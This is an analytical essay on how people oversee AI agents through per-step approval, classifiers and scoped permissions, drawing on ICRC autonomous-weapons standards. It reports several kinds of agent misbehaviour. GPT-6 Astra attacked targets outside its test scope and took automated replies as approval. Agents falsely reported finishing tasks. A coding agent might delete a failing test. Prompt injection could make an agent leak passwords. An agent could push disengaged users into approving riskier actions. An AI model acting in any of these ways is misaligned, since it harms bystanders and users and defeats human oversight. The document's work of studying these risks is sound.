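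Anthropic also gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a classifier (a second AI model that checks proposed actions) decides which to block. The classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Human reviewers caught six that it missed, so if both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because the code was not theirs and they lost nothing if it was deleted. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but testers who reached their fiftieth request may also have differed from the others, for instance by clicking through faster. Even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would still miss most of them.

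South and colleagues had warned of this "prompt fatigue" before the experiment, citing research on security analysts who receive too many alerts. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with goals of its own could exploit a user's disengagement to gradually persuade them to approve riskier actions.

People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. The rejections show that users read the plans, though some of the difference must come from taste. A programmer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database, but there is little to dislike about a command that lists the files in a folder.

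Many users stop answering requests altogether. Anthropic's earlier study, which covered late 2025 and early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

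Anthropic interprets this as a change of method: experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that these users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The data fit either interpretation. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), but also because the agent was slow, hung or did too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%). An interruption therefore shows that the user was present, but not necessarily that they were checking for mistakes. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may have been watching closely or may have been away.

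The same study covered nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for very complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Anthropic had its own model classify these actions and could not see whether someone reviewed the work later.

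Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the agent, and it published the August figures to justify making auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its comparisons of real sessions were not experiments, since users had chosen which mode to use. The figures on the testers deserve more weight because each tester and the classifier judged the same command, but Anthropic paid for that study and chose to compare the testers with the classifier.

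Cursor's coding tool has a similar automatic reviewer. The company reports that the reviewer interrupts the user at least once in only about 7% of chats. In the rest, the user is never asked to decide anything, and the figure doesn't show how many of those chats contained something a person should have seen.

### Why a good scope can protect better than constant approval

Requiring approval for every step may protect people less than a single well-considered set of limits if they approve almost everything, even though it looks like the most demanding form of oversight.

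Imagine 100 long sessions, each with one dangerous command that comes up after dozens of harmless ones. If users catch such commands as rarely as the testers did late in their sessions, approving every step will stop about five of them. A set of permissions that makes 60 of the 100 commands impossible will stop those 60, even if nobody is paying attention. (The 60 is an assumption. A real figure would depend on the permissions and on whether the agent keeps to them.)

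Reducing the number of requests would not close this gap alone, because the testers let through about five of every six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The permissions do better in the example because they do not rely on anyone noticing the danger in time.

A limit can also apply to a total that no single request shows. If an agent requests eleven payments of $390, each may look reasonable on its own, but a $4,000 cap on the total allows ten and blocks the eleventh.

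All this assumes that somebody chose the limits well, but people can approve a scope as carelessly as a single command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad in practice, such as allowing any Python program. It doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with standing rules. Either way, many people who were tired of answering requests approved a scope that excludes hardly anything. In the example of the 100 sessions, such a rule might stop none of the dangerous commands.

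Some developers now offer automatic review, but it does not return the decision to a person. Air-defence crews had already shown how readily people come to trust software that is usually right. Anthropic still recommends that users carefully review high-stakes changes to the live systems their customers depend on, rather than rely on its auto mode.

Human attention is limited, so it makes sense to save it for decisions where it matters most. In a study of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions in a session and asked only about the irreversible ones would send its user about two requests. Most people could read both properly, especially if the agent explained what it was about to do and why.

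It is difficult to pick the right two. Feng et al. and South et al. both warn that an agent may fail to recognize which actions are consequential. The office manager could have required the agent to get her consent before any nonrefundable purchase. If the software recognized that a "Basic Light" fare is nonrefundable, she would then have seen the stopover and the flight times before the agent paid, and might have remembered her call with Dana.

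## Whether the weapons argument carries over to AI agents

The ICRC requires commanders to judge, before they activate an autonomous weapon, every strike that its limits allow. By the same standard, the person who approves an AI agent's scope would have to judge in advance every act that the scope allows. The office manager did not do this for her conference trip, because she never considered the flights within her scope that clashed with a client meeting. But some of the reasons for the ICRC's strictness may not apply to her, since a bad strike kills people, while a bad booking costs her some money and means she has to apologize to Dana.

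### Authors who compare weapons and agents

The weapons debate has influenced writing about AI. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reports that in 2017 the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns proposed meaningful human control as a guiding principle for AI generally.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) compares the ICRC's guidance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and argues that both treat the ability to abort in real time as a primary difference between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy. It therefore gives that ability the largest weight, 0.30, in a score for human control. Understanding the system and predicting its actions count for 0.25 each, and time to intervene and later auditing count for 0.10 each. If each factor is scored from 0 to 1, a system that nobody can stop and that leaves no time to intervene could score at most 0.60, however well its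 users understood its limits. The weights are illustrative, and the paper found no published research that would settle them. The ICRC's recent papers are also less strict about stopping a weapon than this comparison implies, since they call for supervision only where it is feasible.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) deals more directly with judgement made in advance. Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, applies the CCW's standard of context-appropriate human judgement and control to agents that would combine battlefield data from many sensors. She accepts that people need not decide every step, but thinks human judgement must at least be a key part of the explanation for an outcome.

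In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent to work out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent divides the task into smaller ones, chooses which sensors to use, and decides how much confidence is enough and when to consult a person. If it picks the wrong truck, the commander's order and the designers' tests will do little to explain why. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for this work in the foreseeable future. She bases her argument on how these agents function, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using them.

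Davidovic writes about targeting, and the ICRC about weapons. Applying their standards to agents that shop or write software is an extrapolation, so the conclusions below are inferences from their reasoning.

### A lamp and a command line

Suppose a woman wants a desk lamp. She lets a shopping agent make one purchase of up to $200, within 24 hours, from three shops she names. Her payment service enforces the cap and will pay only once, and a filter blocks all other websites.

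If each of the three shops sells 40 desk lamps for less than $200, the agent can make 120 possible purchases or none at all. She has not looked at the lamps, but she can judge them as a group. Whichever one the agent buys, she will spend no more than $200 and one of the shops will learn her address. If the shops are reputable, the lamp is unlikely to be a fire hazard. She may dislike it, but she can probably return it.

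Her judgement depends on the limits, much as a naval commander's depends on the setting being open sea. If she had asked for "a present for my nephew" instead of a desk lamp, the agent could have bought an air rifle. If she had allowed any online shop, she would have had to consider fraudulent ones.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program, and gives it a command line and network access for two hours. If the agent chooses among 20 tools at each of 50 steps, there are 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences of tools, not counting the choice of what to type into each one. Nobody could review more than a tiny fraction of them.

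The scope is hard to judge, but not because that number is large. The shopping agent might also take 50 steps and choose among 20 links at each one, which would give it just as many routes through the shops' websites. But every route ends with the agent buying one of 120 lamps or buying nothing. A munition searching the open sea can also follow countless flight paths, and its commander can ignore the differences between them because every path ends in a strike on an enemy warship or in no strike.

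The coding agent's routes can lead to very different kinds of results. It might repair the fault, delete the developer's family photographs, publish a password, email a customer, rent servers at the company's expense or break into a stranger's website. Some of these take only one command, so limiting the agent to one step instead of 50 would hardly make the scope easier to judge.

The developer could instead have the agent work on a copy of the program, in an isolated environment with no network access, passwords or personal files. Its only output would be a proposed change, which the developer could accept or reject. The agent would still have about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, but as long as the isolation held, the worst result would be a useless proposal and a ruined copy, and the developer could judge that before the agent started. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the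 security of AI agents, suggests a related arrangement in which a coding agent may write changes and propose tests, but someone independent must review security-sensitive changes before they become part of the program.

An approver therefore does not have to list every act to meet the ICRC's standard. The approver only needs to know which kinds of effect are possible and how bad each could be, and be able to justify them all. The lamp buyer and the developer who isolates the agent can do this, but the developer who gives the agent an open command line cannot.

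The ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack that must be lawful by itself, but an agent can do harm through many acts that would each be acceptable alone. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would have rejected that pattern, even though she would not have objected to any single refusal.

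To judge this agent in advance, she would have to consider combinations of acts as well as single acts. The lamp buyer avoids this problem by allowing only one purchase. If she renewed that permission every day for a year, the agent could spend $73,000 on lamps without breaking a limit.

### What takes the place of area, time, number and target

The limits on weapons have rough counterparts for agents:

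| Limit on a weapon | Closest limit on an agent | Shopping agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Sites, systems and accounts it can reach | Three shops | The computer and anything on the network |
| Duration | Time until the permission expires | 24 hours | Two hours |
| Number of engagements | Cap on acts or on total spending | One purchase, $200 | None |
| Type of target | Kinds of act and object | Buying a desk lamp | Almost anything a command can do |

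Distance limits what a weapon can reach, but an AI agent with open internet access can reach a server on another continent as easily as one in the next room. For an agent, the equivalent of confining a weapon to a small area is a short list of permitted sites. Such a list can be easier to enforce than a boundary on a map. False position signals may lead a munition outside its search area, whereas a network filter that the agent cannot change can block connections to every site not on the list. The filter helps less if a permitted site lets the agent reach beyond the list, as an email service does.

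Time limits are less informative for agents than for weapons. The coding agent has two hours, a twelfth of the shopping agent's time, but can do far more damage. At one act every ten seconds, it could carry out 720 acts. Some effects may also begin after the permission expires, for example if the agent schedules a program to run at midnight or creates a login that keeps working.

A cap on the number of acts has the same weakness, because one command can delete 10,000 files and one email can reach every customer. A cap on spending works much better because it limits the harm itself. Nobody can similarly set a weapon to stop once it has caused a certain amount of civilian harm.

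For an AI agent, the counterpart of a military objective by nature would be an act that is harmless almost anywhere, such as adding up a column of figures. Deleting a folder is more like striking a requisitioned truck, because whether it is justified depends on how people are using the folder at that moment.

### Facts that change and acts that can be undone

AI agents are easier to limit than weapons because software can apply many conditions at the moment an agent acts. The payment service checks the amount when the agent tries to pay for the lamp, so the buyer does not have to predict prices. A weapon's crew, by contrast, has to predict whether civilians will be near the target hours later.

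This works only for facts that the software can read. If a colleague mentions over lunch that he has started keeping contracts in a folder called "old", no permission system will detect that the folder has become important. Baum and colleagues add that a new fact can make a sensible instruction wrong in a particular case, and that fuller wording would not have prevented this. In their example, the head of a research group normally lets the agent decline unsolicited media requests, but she would want to hear from a long-standing collaborator who was writing as a journalist.

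The biggest advantage of AI agents over autonomous weapons is that people can undo much of what an agent does, whereas a commander cannot undo a strike. A buyer can return a lamp that an agent ordered, and a developer can restore deleted code from a backup. An approver can therefore allow actions that may turn out to be wrong, provided that someone will notice in time and can correct them without unreasonable effort or expense.

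*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who made use of this. Agents wrote the code and did much of the technical review, but the operator decided which changes went into the live system and which lessons the agents would keep for later work. The agents had no access to the live system's data. The operator concentrated on the points where the agents' output became lasting or had consequences, rather than inspecting the code line by line. Adding a reviewing agent did not remove the burden, because the operator then had to judge how much that agent had checked. A single project can show that this arrangement can work, but not how often it prevents harm.

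Other acts by an agent, such as publishing a password or a medical record, cannot be undone. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends that accountable people decide in advance which acts are reversible, which need review before the agent acts and which nobody may delegate, and revisit those decisions as conditions change.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against fully autonomous agents by comparing them with weapons. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by cross-checking warning systems. The episode is good evidence for keeping a human check before a catastrophic and irreversible act, but it has little bearing on an agent that can only buy a lamp or propose a change to a copy of a program.

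### Attackers, bystanders and further agents

An enemy can deceive a munition with a decoy, but an attacker may be able to do more to an agent through prompt injection. A dishonest seller could write a product description that steers the shopping agent towards an overpriced lamp, but would gain only one sale of at most $200. Someone who hid instructions in a software package could get the coding agent to send out the developer's passwords, because the agent's scope lets it read files and use the network.

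So the approver has to consider both what the agent would probably do by itself and what an attacker could make it do. A cautious approver would grant only permissions that would be tolerable even if an attacker chose every act. That standard would allow the lamp buyer's permissions but rule out an open command line.

People who approve an AI agent's actions often lack the information to judge what they are approving. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a person who answers "allow this action?" cannot see what authority they are lending. It compares this person to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. A commander at least knows that the weapon carries a warhead, but a developer who approves a routine command may not know that it also gives the agent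 a stored key to the company's customer database.

The people at risk differ too. Civilians near a radar have not agreed to the commander's plan. The lamp buyer bears most of the cost of a bad lamp and is entitled to risk her own money, but the developer has no right to accept risks on behalf of strangers whose computers the agent might reach. It therefore seems reasonable to apply the ICRC's standard more strictly to effects on other people than to effects on the approver.

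Possible effects are even harder to judge if an agent can hand work to other agents. If the shopping agent could start three helpers and give each a $200 limit, they could spend $600 in total. The cap has to cover them all together, just as a cap on strikes has to cover every weapon in an operation. *Accountable partial understanding* would also require a record that a person can interpret, showing what each agent authorized, under what conditions, and who remained accountable.

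*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people in these chains may become indifferent, and that an organization may include a person only to absorb the blame, a position known as a "moral crumple zone". The paper suggests making reviews a little harder to complete so that overseers have to think. The simplest solution for the developer is to forbid the agent from starting other agents. This is easy with a shopping agent but harder with an agent that has an open command line, which offers many ways to start another program.

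### What the law requires of each

The ICRC based its standard on its interpretation of the duties that commanders owe to the people their attacks may kill. The law does not generally require a shopper to foresee everything an agent might buy. Her approval may mean she has to pay for the lamp, and the developer may be liable if the coding agent damages someone else's computer, but neither breaks the law merely by failing to judge every possible act beforehand. For most agents, then, the ICRC's standard can help measure how much control the approver has, but it does not determine whether the delegation is lawful.

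The comparison is closer for high-risk systems, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a consent screen shown before the work starts does not meet this requirement on its own, because people must also be able to withdraw the agent's authority partway through, and there must be a way to block an action.

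Baum and colleagues are more favourable to oversight in advance, which they consider compatible with Article 14. They argue that reviewing each act defeats the purpose of delegating, while reviewing general patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harm. But they require the user to state the purposes of the work, what the agent may do, which values and commitments it must respect, and when it must hand a decision back. The user must then inspect what the agent did and revise the instructions. Under both accounts, someone who approves an agent's scope and never checks its work is not overseeing it.

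### Tracking and tracing

Agents have a mixed result under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. They can do better than the munition over the city on tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. An agent built on a language model can respond to much more than a radar signal, including facts its user never mentioned. For example, the shopping agent might read that the maker has recalled a lamp because of a faulty plug, and choose a different lamp.

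Agents may not do this reliably. Baum and colleagues distinguish between *proximal* reasons, which concern the immediate act, and *distal* reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. In one illustration, a self-driving car brakes and merges correctly but ignores its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests could delete the test that fails, which responds to the request but ignores the developer's reason for having tests. Baum and colleagues also cite Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models did well on neatly prepared ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts in a noisy context. Agents usually work in noisy contexts, among hundreds of unsorted files or emails.

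The lamp buyer can tolerate poor tracking because her limits restrict the harm it can do. If the agent ignores her wish to buy less plastic, she gets a lamp she doesn't want. The developer with the open command line depends on good tracking to avoid serious harm.

The buyer meets the tracing condition fairly easily, since she understands what her agent can do and can accept responsibility for it. With the coding agent, the understanding and the responsibility may lie with different parties. The company that trained the model has studied how it behaves but knows nothing about this particular computer. The developer is responsible for the computer but may not know how the model behaves when a task becomes difficult. A contract can settle which of them pays for damage, but it doesn't give either the missing knowledge. An engineer who had set up the isolated environment and studied the model's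 test results would have a much better claim to meet the condition.

Baum and colleagues hold that the user must answer for harm within the user's role, even after taking every reasonable precaution. To answer means to explain and justify, but not always to accept blame. They concede that someone who delegates dozens of decisions an hour has given up control over the particular act that causes harm. They also warn that written limits and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They would postpone using a high-risk agent until it can be made to follow its instructions in a way that its user can inspect and revise.

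### When the limits do not hold

The comparison so far has assumed that agents stay within their limits. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often did not. The model completed an attack on targets outside the scope of a security test in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

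These rates do not show how often a shopping agent would break its limits, because AISI was testing for this kind of misconduct and had switched off safeguards designed to block it. The tests involved no live systems, and AISI warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports the opposite trend in its own evaluations, where GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings could be right, since OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation based on internal work with its coding agent, Codex, while AISI's comes from cyber tests. An approver would still need to know whether her own task is more like the Codex work or the cyber tests.

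Even a low rate of scope breaches matters to people who delegate often. If an agent left its scope in 1% of sessions, independently each time, a developer who ran 200 sessions would have an 87% chance of at least one breach.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule that an agent must ask first therefore gives little protection unless a person reads the request and the agent waits for that person's answer.

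OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became publicly available later that autumn, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The developer found the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but a customer writing a scope for the model could hardly have discovered it by reading the permissions.

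How much a breach matters depends on what enforces the limit. Davidovic observes that a language model may have to interpret even a designer's explicit rules about when an agent must consult a person. The payment service enforces the shopping agent's spending cap, so the cap does not depend on a model's interpretation.

An incident during AISI's testing in July 2026 shows the difference between a written limit and an enforced one. OpenAI says the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but AISI had also given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. Across 122 attempts at two tests, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people and organizations, according to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. These actions failed,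 and AISI knew of no resulting harm. The people targeted had no part in the tests and had not approved anything.

Approvers should therefore judge what an agent could do by its access as well as its instructions. By that standard, the scope of action in AISI's tests was the internet.

### Harm within the limits

Better enforcement would not prevent harm that an agent does while staying within its scope. Some failures in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could be of this kind. Shapira and colleagues tried to provoke failures in agents running on live systems and, according to Baum and colleagues, catalogued eleven types. Some clearly involved unauthorized conduct, such as obeying people who did not own the agent. But agents also reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. Limits on tools, time or spending do not rule out a false report. If an agent falsely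 reports that it has finished a backup, and a developer believes it and wipes the original disk, the agent has broken none of those limits.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, so their catalogue does not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The dispute over Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, is a documented case of harm to a real customer. The chatbot was much simpler than a coding agent, and it did not spend money or enter a forbidden system. It misled the customer while doing the job the airline had given it, which was to answer questions. A narrower scope could have prevented this only by excluding questions about fares. Otherwise, somebody at the airline would have had to check the chatbot's answers before customers relied on them, or soon enough afterwards to correct the mistake.
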